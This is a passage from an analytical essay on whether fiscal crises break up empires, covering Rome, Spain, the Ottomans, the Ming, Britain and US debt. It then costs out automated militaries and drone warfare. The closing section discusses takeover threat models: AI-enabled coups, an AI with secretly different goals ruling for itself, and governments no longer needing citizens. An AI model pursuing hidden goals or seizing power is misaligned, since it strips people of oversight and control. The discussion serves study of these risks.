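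Most of the American empire survived this. England took Jamaica in 1655, but Spain held most of its mainland colonies until the independence wars of the early nineteenth century, which began after Napoleon deposed the Spanish king. Ferguson notes that from about 1650 the colonies spent a growing share of their revenue on administration and their own defence, in the Caribbean, Chile and the Philippines. As a result, less silver reached Madrid, but the garrisons depended less on Castile's taxes and credit.

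## Did other indebted or debasing empires break up?

Writers on this subject often return to Rome and Spain, largely because both ran short of money and lost provinces. But a list of fallen empires cannot show that fiscal trouble causes breakup, because a fair test must also count the empires that went broke and survived, and those that broke up with money in the treasury.

A list of fallen empires cannot show whether fiscal crises made breakup more likely, because that also depends on how many surviving empires had crises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 empires broke up, 16 of them after a fiscal crisis, and 80 survived. If 64 of the survivors also had crises, then 16 of the 80 empires with crises broke up and 4 of the 20 without, which is 20 per cent in both groups, so a crisis made no difference. If only 16 of the survivors had crises, then 50 per cent of the empires with crises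 broke up, compared with 6 per cent of those without.

Frequent crises also make coincidences likely. The Spanish crown stopped payment ten times between 1557 and 1666, never more than 21 years apart, so Portugal's secession at any point in that period would have fallen within 21 years of a default, whatever its cause.

### Sorting the cases

In the table below, a state counts as being in fiscal trouble if it defaulted, rapidly debased its coin, left much of its army unpaid for months, needed emergency loans from abroad, or spent more than half its budget on debt service. The columns show whether it lost large territories within about thirty years.

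| | Lost large territories | Kept its main territories |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiscal trouble** | Rome, 260; Spain, 1640; Ming China, 1644; Ottomans, 1875; Britain, 1945; Soviet Union, 1991 | Rome after 301; Ottomans, 1586; Prussia, 1756–63; France, 1788; Britain, 1815 |
| **No such trouble** | Alexander's empire, 323 BC; Britain, 1776; Portugal, 1974 | Rome, 100–160; Britain, 1860–1913 |

The table shows that an empire can survive a fiscal crisis and can break up without one. Prussia paid for much of the Seven Years War with debased coin and kept Silesia, the province its enemies wanted back. France defaulted in 1788 and within twenty years had conquered much of Europe, though it lost Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), its richest colony, to a slave revolt. The cases are not a random sample, so the number in each box can't be used to estimate the odds of a breakup.

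Alexander the Great captured a Persian treasure that ancient writers put at 180,000 talents of silver, and his generals still divided his empire after he died. Portugal had little public debt and a large gold reserve in 1974. Army officers tired of thirteen years of war in Africa overthrew the government that year, and all five of its African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

The American Revolution is harder to classify. Ferguson notes that it began with the tax demands of a heavily indebted British state, much as Portugal's revolt of 1640 followed Spanish demands for war money. But Britain could still borrow cheaply, and loans covered nearly half the cost of its war in America. From 1754 to 1789 the French crown paid about 2.4 percentage points more interest than Britain on comparable debt. Britain kept its credit after losing the colonies. France defaulted five years after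 the peace, despite having been on the winning side.

### Britain's two great debts

Britain came out of both the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War with enormous debts. The figures here are from Ferguson.

| | After 1815 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak debt, share of GDP | 173% | over 250% |
| Peak interest, share of GDP | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Interest compared with military spending | Higher for most of 1818–54 | Lower until the late 1990s |
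| Empire | Expanded | Broke up |

Interest on Britain's debt was a heavier burden after 1815, when its empire was growing. Britain founded Singapore in 1819, annexed New Zealand in 1840 and conquered the Punjab in 1849. Its governments ran budget surpluses, the economy industrialised, and interest rates fell. No European rival could challenge its navy. Expansion was cheap for British taxpayers because Indian taxes paid for the army that did most of the fighting in Asia.

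By 1945 Britain had lost that last advantage. It had agreed to pay much of the cost of Indian troops serving abroad, and ended the war owing India more than £1 billion. It borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States and more than $1 billion from Canada to pay for imports. Within about a week in February 1947, the government referred Palestine to the United Nations, said it would leave India by June 1948, and told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey.

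Lack of money clearly affected when Britain gave up its colonies, but it does not explain why India wanted to leave, or why British officials doubted they could rely on Indian soldiers after the 1946 Royal Indian Navy mutiny. Independence for Malaya is also hard to explain by finances alone. Malaya's rubber and tin earned dollars that Britain badly needed, and Britain fought a communist insurgency there from 1948, but it still granted independence in 1957. Debt made it more expensive to hold colonies by force, but Britain would have needed much less force if the people there had been willing to stay in the empire.

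British bondholders paid for part of the adjustment. The government held interest rates down with controls on prices and capital while inflation reduced the real value of the debt. This avoided default, though the pound went through crises in 1949, 1967 and 1976.

### Four centuries of Ottoman debasement

The Ottoman sultans debased their coins both as their empire grew and as it shrank. In *A Monetary History of the Ottoman Empire* (2000), the economic historian Şevket Pamuk traced the silver content of the akçe, a small coin, and of the larger kuruş that later replaced it as the main unit.

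| Period | Silver lost from the main coin | Territory |
|---|---|---|
| 1444–81 | About 30% | Conquered Constantinople, Serbia and Bosnia |
| 1585–86 | 44% | Later lost recent conquests in the Caucasus, kept the older provinces |
| 1808–44 | 83% | Lost Greece and Algeria; Serbia and Egypt became largely self-governing |

The Ottoman debasement of the 1580s hurt soldiers. In 1589 the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, rose in Istanbul because he had paid them in debased coin. They demanded and got the heads of the officials responsible. Revolts spread through Anatolia over the following decades, and some rebels were discharged or unpaid soldiers. But the empire recovered, and it took Crete from Venice in 1669.

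Ottoman debasement and territorial loss coincided in the nineteenth century, but the Greeks revolted in 1821, before the steepest cuts in the coin's silver content. The sultan made those cuts between 1828 and 1831, during and after a war with Russia, to pay for wars that had already begun. British, French and Russian warships destroyed his fleet at Navarino in 1827, which did more for Greek independence than debasement did.

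The Ottoman government stopped debasing silver in 1844 and took its first foreign loan in 1854, during the Crimean War. It could mint more kuruş, but it owed its foreign lenders pounds and francs. According to Ferguson, interest on foreign debt took more than half of government revenue by the 1870s, and debt service in 1875 was 2.7 times military spending. That October, the government announced that it would pay only half the interest in cash.

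After the Ottoman default, Russia defeated the empire in the war of 1877–78, and the peace made Serbia, Romania and Montenegro independent and gave Bulgaria self-government. By a common estimate, the empire lost about two-fifths of its land. But the revolt that started the crisis broke out in Herzegovina in the summer of 1875, a few months before the default. Its causes were partly fiscal, since tax collectors had demanded full payment after a bad harvest. The default also made British investors less sympathetic to the empire, and Britain did not fight for the Ottomans in 1877 as it had in the 1850s, though reports of massacres in Bulgaria probably did more to turn British opinion.

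In 1881 foreign creditors took control of several Ottoman taxes, including those on tobacco. This protected bondholders, but a budget crisis in 1906 left the army unpaid for months, and Ferguson counts some 17 mutinies through 1908. That year officers in Macedonia forced the sultan to restore the constitution. During the confusion Bulgaria declared full independence and Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which it had occupied since 1878. The episode is good evidence that unpaid soldiers can weaken an empire, although the Ottoman government had not controlled either territory in practice for thirty years.

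### The Ming army goes unpaid

Late Ming China fits the fiscal explanation better than most cases. From 1618 the dynasty fought the Manchus on its north-eastern frontier, and by 1639 it had added three surtaxes for the army. These were supposed to raise well over 15 million taels of silver a year, several times what the main treasury had received before the war. Much of this never arrived, because rich landowners avoided their share and farmers in the poor north-west could not pay.

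In 1628 the garrison at Ningyuan, a key fortress against the Manchus, mutinied after four months without pay. The following year the Ming emperor cut the government's courier service to save money. According to the usual account, Li Zicheng, who became the most successful rebel leader, was among the men who lost their jobs. Unpaid soldiers also joined the rebels. When Li reached Beijing in April 1644, the garrison had not been paid for months and hardly resisted. The emperor had begged his relatives and officials for contributions but received little. After he hanged himself, Li's men tortured the same officials until they handed over far more than they had given him.

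China as a whole was rich enough to defend itself, since its taxes were light compared with those of western Europe, but the government could not collect enough of that wealth in time. Drought, famine and epidemics in the 1630s and 1640s reduced what it could collect and gave the rebels recruits, so even a well-run treasury would have been under great strain.

China did not stay divided for long either. Fiscal failure destroyed the Ming dynasty, but its empire passed nearly whole to the Manchus' Qing dynasty. A Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight Li, and they took Beijing within weeks. Ming princes held parts of the south until the early 1660s, but the Qing eventually ruled everything the Ming had ruled and a great deal more.

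### What the lifespans of states can tell us

A larger sample would help, but the datasets on how long states last mostly record dates, not budgets. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) studied 41 ancient empires. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans fitted a pattern in which the risk of ending stays the same as an empire ages. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied 324 premodern states and found instead that the risk rose during roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

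Neither study tests fiscal causes, but Arbesman's average lifespan of 220 years gives a baseline. If the yearly risk of ending is constant, about 13 per cent of empires will end in any thirty-year period. So about one in eight empires would end within thirty years of debasing their coin even if debasement had no effect.

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff counted at least 250 defaults on foreign debt between 1800 and 2009. Most of the defaulting states kept their territory, but many were small republics with no provinces to lose, so the count is a better guide to ordinary states than to empires. To measure the risk for empires, researchers would need the dates of fiscal crises in every large state, including crises that had little effect and that few people have studied.

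### Ferguson's law

Ferguson proposes a more precise rule, though it concerns great-power status rather than breakup. A great power that spends more on debt service than on defence risks losing that status. Its government finds it easier to cut the army than to upset bondholders or voters, and the weaker army then makes a challenge more likely. He named the rule after Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who warned that governments borrow to hide the risks they run.

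The next table sets the years when powers were over the line, mostly by his account, beside what happened to their territory.

| Power | Debt service above military spending | Territory |
|---|---|---|
| Castile | 1575–83 | Lost most of the Low Countries in 1576, began to recover the south; gained Portugal in 1580 |
| Dutch Republic | 1714–29 | Kept its provinces |
| France | 1780s | Did not break up |
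| Britain | Most of 1818–54; 1857–61; 1869–84 | Expanded |
| Britain | 1920–36 | Lost most of Ireland in 1922 |
| Britain | Not between 1945 and the late 1990s | Lost nearly all its colonies |
| Ottomans | 1872, 1874–75 | Large losses in 1878 |
| Austria-Hungary | Most years from 1867 to 1912 | Gained Bosnia; broke up in 1918 |
| Germany | Not between 1893 and 1913 | Lost its colonies and border provinces in 1919 |
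| United States | 1790–1809; 1920s; since 2024 | Bought Louisiana in 1803 |

The line predicts breakup poorly. Austria-Hungary was over it for nearly forty years without losing territory, and broke up after defeat in the First World War. Germany lost territory in the same war, although its central government had spent about ten times as much on its forces as on debt before 1914. The German states also had large debts of their own, so that ratio makes Germany's finances look stronger than they were. The United States was over the line when it bought Louisiana, mostly with borrowed money, and roughly doubled its size.

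Ferguson's law fits loss of rank somewhat better than it fits breakup. Spain in the late seventeenth century, France in the 1780s and the Ottomans in the 1870s were all losing ground to rivals. Britain in 1818–54 is a serious exception, which Ferguson sets aside when he turns to the United States because Britain was then expanding. But the law is supposed to predict whether a power is about to rise or fall, so its users cannot know beforehand which periods to leave out.

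His strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from Britain between the wars. Debt interest took more than two-fifths of public spending in the late 1920s, and in 1933 it cost 5.5 per cent of GDP, while the armed forces cost 2.4 per cent. Governments froze military budgets and accepted a treaty that limited the navy's battleships. In 1931 a pay cut of up to 25 per cent led about 1,000 sailors to mutiny at Invergordon in Scotland, which set off a run on the pound. Britain then rearmed too late to deter Hitler. Debt was one reason, but voters also dreaded another war, and Neville Chamberlain, as chancellor, resisted borrowing for weapons. Interest rates had fallen by then, so he could probably have borrowed more.

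Castile shows a weakness in Ferguson's measure, because its debt service overtook its military spending while its finances were improving. Ferguson calls this episode brief and dates the real crisis later. In the accounts that Drelichman and Voth reconstructed, average military spending fell by about a tenth after 1574, as fighting eased in the Low Countries and the Mediterranean, while debt service rose by about a tenth. If military spending had not fallen, the two would have been about equal. Revenue grew so much that debt service dropped from 60 to 44 per cent of revenue, and the budget was in surplus.

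After 1585 Philip II more than doubled military spending and was safely back within the limit, but he was also running large deficits, and he defaulted in 1596. A government can always stay within the limit for a while by borrowing more for its army. Peace may push a country over the limit without any new debt, because a country with fewer enemies can spend less on defence.

Ferguson concedes that a great power may spend more on interest than on defence after a complete victory, that it can get back within this limit if its economy grows faster than the interest rate for long enough, and that a default brings it back only until it borrows again. He also notes that every great power was within the limit in 1913, just before a disastrous war. These caveats are sensible, but they make his law hard to refute, especially as he does not say how many years count as an "extended period". He also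 chose powers that had carried large debts for a long time and resembled the United States, so his sample leaves out most great powers that declined without much debt.

### The United States since 2024

American interest payments passed defence spending in 2024, when Ferguson puts interest at 3.1 per cent of GDP and defence at 3.0 per cent. For fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the U.S. Treasury reported $970 billion in net interest and $917 billion in national defence spending. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, interest came to $931 billion and defence to $804 billion, according to the Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

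Net interest was $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026, as Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*. Defence would have cost about $965 billion that year if spending had continued at the pace of the first ten months. The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) defines defence more narrowly and so shows a wider gap, with $1,049 billion in interest and $900 billion in defence spending in the twelve months to June.

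Other published interest figures are higher. Pringle (2026), in *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*, gives $1.14 trillion for 2026. That is interest on the public debt alone, and the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains that net interest is usually smaller because it also counts other interest that the government pays and receives. (The CBO is the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress.)

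The choice of measure matters even more for the law. Ferguson defines debt service as interest plus repayments of principal, but he counts only interest for the United States. Over $10 trillion of federal debt falls due within a year. If those repayments counted, US debt service would be more than ten times defence spending, though the country replaces most of the maturing debt with new loans.

The alarmed reading of US debt starts from how fast interest payments have grown. *The budget deficit swells, while the cost of debt rises* (Peck, 2026) puts them at a record 3.3 per cent of GDP in 2026, up from 1.5 per cent in 2021. Interest took 18.5 per cent of federal revenue in 2025, just above the previous record of 1991, according to an analysis by the investment firm DoubleLine described in *‘Uncharted territory’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Interest rates were much higher in 1991, but debt held by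 the public was about 44 per cent of GDP. It is now about 100 per cent, so a given rise in rates eventually costs more than twice as much relative to the economy.

In February the CBO (2026) projected that US federal debt would reach 120 per cent of GDP by 2036. It expected the government to pay about 4.1 per cent on ten-year bonds in 2026, but the rate had passed 5 per cent by October, after the war with Iran drove up oil prices. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that interest will reach 5.9 per cent of GDP within about ten years if rates stay a percentage point above the forecast (cited in Ma). Pringle notes that long-term rates had fallen again by November.

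On a sceptical reading, comparing interest payments with defence spending exaggerates the danger. Between the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, the United States spent an average of 6.4 per cent of GDP on defence and 1.8 per cent on interest. By 2024, defence had fallen by 3.4 percentage points and interest had risen by 1.3. Lower defence spending therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the change in the gap between them, and most of that reduction came after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the country's main rival. The US interest burden is also less than half of Britain's in 1822.

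The United States also has the advantage of borrowing in its own currency. Philip II could not create silver when a fleet was late, and the Ottoman government could not create pounds. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can create dollars and buy government bonds with them, so the Treasury never has to default for lack of dollars. Congress could still cause a default by refusing to raise the legal limit on federal debt. Japan, which borrows in yen, has owed more than twice its annual output for over a decade without defaulting.

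The American government can create dollars to avoid running out of money, but creating too many causes inflation, much as debasement did. Lenders who expect inflation demand higher interest. How soon that raises the government's costs depends on when its bonds mature. More than 40 per cent of Britain's debt between the wars had no fixed repayment date, so the government could go on paying the old rate whatever happened to prices. About a third of American public debt matures within twelve months, and the Treasury has been replacing long-term bonds with short-term ones. If the rate on $10 trillion of maturing debt rises by one percentage point, yearly interest goes up by $100 billion. Inflation would still harm people who hold long-term bonds, but it would reduce the real value of the debt less than it did for Britain after 1945.

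Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the United States can grow out of its debt if the economy expands by 3 per cent a year. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts the deficit at 6.2 per cent of GDP, including 3.4 per cent for interest, and the debt at 100 per cent. As a rough check of Bessent's claim, the table shows how much the debt would rise relative to GDP in the following year if taxes and non-interest spending stayed the same shares of GDP. Growth in the table includes inflation.

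| Average interest rate | Growth | Rise in debt, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 6% | 0.5 |
| 3.4% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 3.4% | 4% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 4% | 4.0 |

The second row, with 3 per cent real growth and 2 per cent inflation, is close to what Bessent hopes for. The debt still rises slowly, so to stop it rising, growth would also have to raise tax revenue faster than spending. The last row shows what would happen if today's higher interest rates spread to the whole debt, which would take years.

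Ferguson expects Congress to leave the main pension and health programmes alone, so he thinks only a productivity miracle, possibly from artificial intelligence, could bring interest payments back below defence spending. So far the AI boom has probably made federal borrowing more expensive. Large technology companies sold $225 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, and Rogelberg quotes the economist Ed Yardeni, who argues that the Treasury has had to offer higher rates to compete with them.

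## What would an army without soldiers cost?

Hopkins estimated that about four-fifths of Rome's military spending went on pay and retirement bounties, so an emperor with an army of machines could have saved most of it. The United States, which has the world's largest military budget, spends only about a fifth of it on pay for its troops. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines today would save less than we might expect from the history of unpaid armies, unless machines also built, repaired and supplied the army.

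### What the American military budget buys

The table breaks down, in billions of dollars, the budget of the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. The main figures come from the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The last row also subtracts civilian pay, which the department's *Defense Operations and Maintenance Overview* (2025) puts at $117 billion for 2025 and $113 billion for 2026. The 2027 figure assumes that civilian pay stays at its 2026 level. The 2027 column shows the president's request, $350 billion of which depends on a separate bill.

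| Fiscal year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military pay and benefits | 185.5 | 196.9 | 205.1 |
| Operation and maintenance | 339.2 | 354.8 | 430.6 |
| Procurement | 174.1 | 219.2 | 413.1 |
| Research, development and testing | 141.9 | 209.4 | 343.7 |
| Construction, housing and internal funds | 21.2 | 28.8 | 57.5 |
| Total | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |
| Left without military and civilian pay | 559 (65%) | 700 (69%) | 1,132 (78%) |

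Without any military or civilian wages, the 2026 budget would still come to about $700 billion. The department planned to spend $105 billion of that on contract services. If all of that went on wages too, cutting it as well would leave $595 billion, or 59 per cent of the full budget.

Machines also need no medical care, housing or family services. The 2027 request includes about $46 billion for medical care, $21.5 billion for barracks, $12 billion for childcare and other family programmes, and $4.4 billion for family housing. Some of this is civilian pay, which the last row of the table already excludes, and much of the barracks money is for a backlog of repairs. Removing all of these items as well would still leave about $1.05 trillion of the request. A government that dismissed its soldiers would still owe pensions and health care to those who had already retired.

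Pay is becoming a smaller part of the budget because the department wants to spend far more on equipment. Combined spending on procurement and research would more than double between 2025 and 2027. The department also plans to have 40,100 more active troops in 2027 than Congress authorised for 2026, so it is not cutting troops to fund the equipment.

### What drones cost in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of what it costs to fight with large numbers of machines. The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that an operator steers into a target using its camera. The law and policy journal Just Security puts its price at $300 to $400. Ukraine made a few thousand FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine expected to make 6 or 7 million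 in 2026. At $400 each, 7 million would cost $2.8 billion, about a seventieth of what the United States pays its troops.

In 2024 the Ukrainian government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones for a total of 114 billion hryvnias, or about $1,700 each, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study from a Polish research institute. Larger drones cost much more. The FP-1, which can strike deep inside Russia, costs $55,000, according to Scroll.media's *Ukraine Produces 3,000 Long-Range FP-1 Drones Monthly*. By August 2026 Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports. If they all cost as much as an FP-1, the yearly cost would rise from $6 billion to $20 billion.

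Most attack drones also miss or do too little damage. OSW reports estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, and that in 2024 jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of all drones on both sides. If 60 to 80 per cent of strikes fail, an army uses between two and a half and five FPV drones for each target it destroys, which still costs only $1,000 to $2,000. Chiu (2026) reports in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* that a $400 drone destroyed a Russian helicopter worth $19 million in July 2026. Such stories leave out the drones that missed, but even a thousand attempts would have cost only about 2 per cent of the helicopter's price.

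With drones, Ukraine needs fewer people at the front, but it still needs some. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres that dozens of soldiers used to hold from trenches. The trade site DroneXL (2026), citing a profile in The Economist, reports that the forces under the drone commander Robert Brovdi make up 2 per cent of the army and spend $878 on materiel for each Russian they kill. That figure excludes the operators' pay and the cost of the rest of the army, which still has to hold ground and supply the drone crews. OSW doubts that drones will ever fully replace artillery and other conventional weapons.

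### What it costs to shoot them down

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones at Ukraine between 11 and 17 May 2026. Russia paid about $193,000 for each of its Shahed drones in 2023. At that price the attack would have cost about $480 million, but the actual cost was probably much lower because many of the drones were decoys. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, so firing one at every drone would have cost Ukraine $10 billion, and no country makes that many Patriots.

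Ukraine instead built interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. If each interceptor cost $5,000 (an invented figure) and Ukraine needed three to bring down each attacker, it could have stopped the whole week's attack for under $40 million.

That advantage did not last, because Russia switched to faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to stop a smaller share of incoming drones. By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of the jet drones, according to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). President Zelensky said captured documents showed that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

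A defender may still be right to fire a $4 million missile at a cheap drone if the drone would otherwise destroy a power station. But the defender may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. The American budget request for 2027 includes $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion, about 38% as much, for defences against drones.

### How far armed forces have automated

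In October 2025, according to OSW, human operators still decided when Ukrainian drones would strike. Ukrainian designers were developing drones that could steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the operator's signal, but the software could not yet reliably find a weak point on a tank. Russia dealt with jamming by connecting drones to their operators with long fibre-optic cables. This works well but saves no labour, because somebody still has to fly each drone.

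The United States plans to combine its scattered drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to choose a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must approve a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. They described the command's mission as building cheap unmanned forces in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange".

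The command will still need many people. The armed services must create career fields for robotics under the same memo, and each will set up its own branch of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

### The cost of a fleet

Suppose a ruler keeps N machines that cost p each. Every year he loses or wears out a fraction d of them and buys replacements, and he spends m on upkeep for each machine. Then:

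yearly cost = N(dp + m)

In a war d can exceed 1, because the ruler may have to replace the whole fleet several times a year. The table applies the formula to three fleets. The prices of the two kinds of drone are based on the Ukrainian figures above, and their wartime losses on the assumption that Ukraine uses up every drone it makes. The other numbers are invented.

| Fleet | N | p | m | d in peace | Cost in peace | d in war | Cost in war |
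|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | 1,000,000 | $400 | $20 | 0.3 | $0.14bn | 7 | $2.8bn |
| Long-range drones | 10,000 | $55,000 | $2,000 | 0.1 | $0.08bn | 11 | $6.1bn |
| Robot aircraft | 1,000 | $20m | $2m | 0.04 | $2.8bn | 0.3 | $8.0bn |
| Total | | | | | $3.0bn | | $16.9bn |

This machine army's yearly cost rises more than fivefold when war begins. The White House (2026) puts the average compensation of enlisted troops at over $90,000 for 2027, so paying 100,000 soldiers would cost about $9 billion a year in peace and war alike, before bonuses and equipment. The machine army costs a third as much as those soldiers in peacetime and nearly twice as much in wartime, so a long war could strain a ruler's finances very quickly.

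He could stockpile machines in peacetime, but they might be out of date when he needed them. If new countermeasures made every design useless within two years, d would be at least 0.5 even in peace, and the three fleets would cost $12.5 billion a year, nearly all of it for the aircraft. Stockpiling cheap drones is much less of a risk, and new software might keep some older machines useful.

Human operators would also add to the cost. If the million small drones needed 10,000 operators at $90,000 each a year, the operators would cost $900 million a year. That is 87 per cent of that fleet's cost in peacetime but 24 per cent in wartime. Full autonomy would therefore save a larger share of the cost in peacetime, when the drones are in storage.

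The ruler also can't replace machines faster than his factories can build them, however much money he has. If they make 7 million small drones a year and he loses the equivalent of his whole fleet seven times a year, he can keep a million in service. If better jamming raises that to 14 times a year, the fleet shrinks to 500,000 unless he doubles production.

### The wages inside a machine's price

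The price of a drone includes the wages of the people who assembled it, and part of the price of its motor is the wages of the people who made the motor. Suppose that at every stage of production, half the price goes on wages, 20 per cent goes to owners as profit, rent or interest, and 30 per cent buys parts and materials from other firms, which divide their own revenue in the same way. Wages then account for:

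0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 71 per cent

The price of a $400 drone would end up as $286 in somebody's wages and $114 in income for owners. If the $700 billion left in the 2026 budget bought only goods like this, another $500 billion would be wages. Only about $200 billion, a fifth of the whole budget, would go to the owners of factories, mines, land and patents.

Automation could eliminate wages at every stage of production. A ruler who owned the mines and factories would also pay no profit or rent to anyone else, so his army might cost him almost no money. But each drone would still use copper, lithium, electricity and machine time, as well as the extra machines and energy needed to replace the workers.

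The 2027 request already includes some of these costs, such as $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure (equal to 22 per cent of military pay) and $48.8 billion to deal with shortages of critical minerals. OSW found that in 2024 China made 98 per cent of the lightest drones that Ukraine imported. A ruler who depends on a rival for parts could lose his army's supplies even if he had plenty of money and no wages to pay.

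Machine time matters because factories that make weapons can't make more factories at the same time. Suppose the ruler's machines could increase their number by 20 per cent a year if they did nothing else. If a quarter of them make weapons, growth drops to 15 per cent, and after ten years he has 35 per cent fewer machines than if none had made weapons. Kennedy worried that armies took investment away from the rest of the economy, and that could still happen under a ruler who had no soldiers or workers to pay.

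## Would an AI ruler with automated production escape the fiscal squeeze?

An AI system that governed a territory and made everything with machines would owe no wages, and it might not need taxpayers or lenders either. It would escape most of the fiscal pressures on Roman emperors and Spanish kings. But its energy, materials, computing power and machine time would still be limited, and armed rivals could force it to use most of them for weapons. No AI has ever ruled a territory, so this answer is inferred mainly from evidence about oil states, industrial statistics and past empires.

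### The case that rulers would no longer need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to run the economy, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems more capable than human experts could replace all these people, and that developers could make the systems loyal to one person. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1. At $1 an hour, a robot working day and night would cost about $8,800 a year, a tenth of what the United States pays an average enlisted soldier.

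They write about people who rule through AI, and mention an AI ruling for itself only in passing, as something that might follow if a coup leader relied on systems that secretly had other goals. The point about soldiers and officials applies to both kinds of ruler, since neither would have to pay humans to obey.

Other writers have argued that states will stop needing taxpayers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they depended on them for taxes, labour and military service. A government funded by AI profits would depend on its citizens less. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue similarly in "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", part of *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI to oil, which a government can sell without educating its citizens.

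Oil states are the best available evidence for this, but the evidence is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway has a lot of oil and one of the highest living standards in the world, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Oil money does not prevent a fiscal squeeze. Venezuela defaulted on its foreign bonds in 2017, after the oil price fell. A ruler who no longer needs taxpayers can still run short of money if his main source of income shrinks.

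Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), arguing that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals exactly and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. An AI's goals are data that it can copy and check for errors, so they need not change as they do when a human ruler dies and a successor takes over. The paper's claim about survival applies to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and arm. Such an institution would start with no serious rival, so the argument does not show that an AI ruler could outlast rivals.

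### How fast could automated industry grow?

If an AI ruler's economy grew fast enough, it might outgrow any expense. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

He used US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and added figures for the equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. Together, these figures determine how fast the economy can copy itself if it puts all its output into more mines, factories and machines. His longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds costs one at a time. The results below assume that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation.

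| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None for labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and deliver | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy is 1.8 times as large after a year. Replacing the workers hardly slows growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots make up 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for construction and 17.1 per cent for machinery. Consumption slows growth much more, and spending on weapons would have the same effect, because weapons don't produce anything. The last row shows roughly what would happen if a ruler spent a little under half of his output on his army.

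The tables are good evidence of what production requires today, but Binder assumes that machines could do every job. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Robot production is growing far more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that it doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of precision gears currently limits output of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year.

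Forecasts also differ enormously. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, suggests that robots might eventually double in number within days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is weak, since flies eat food that other organisms have already made, while an automated economy has to make everything it uses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expects AI to speed up change considerably, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude lower than those of people who predict explosive growth.

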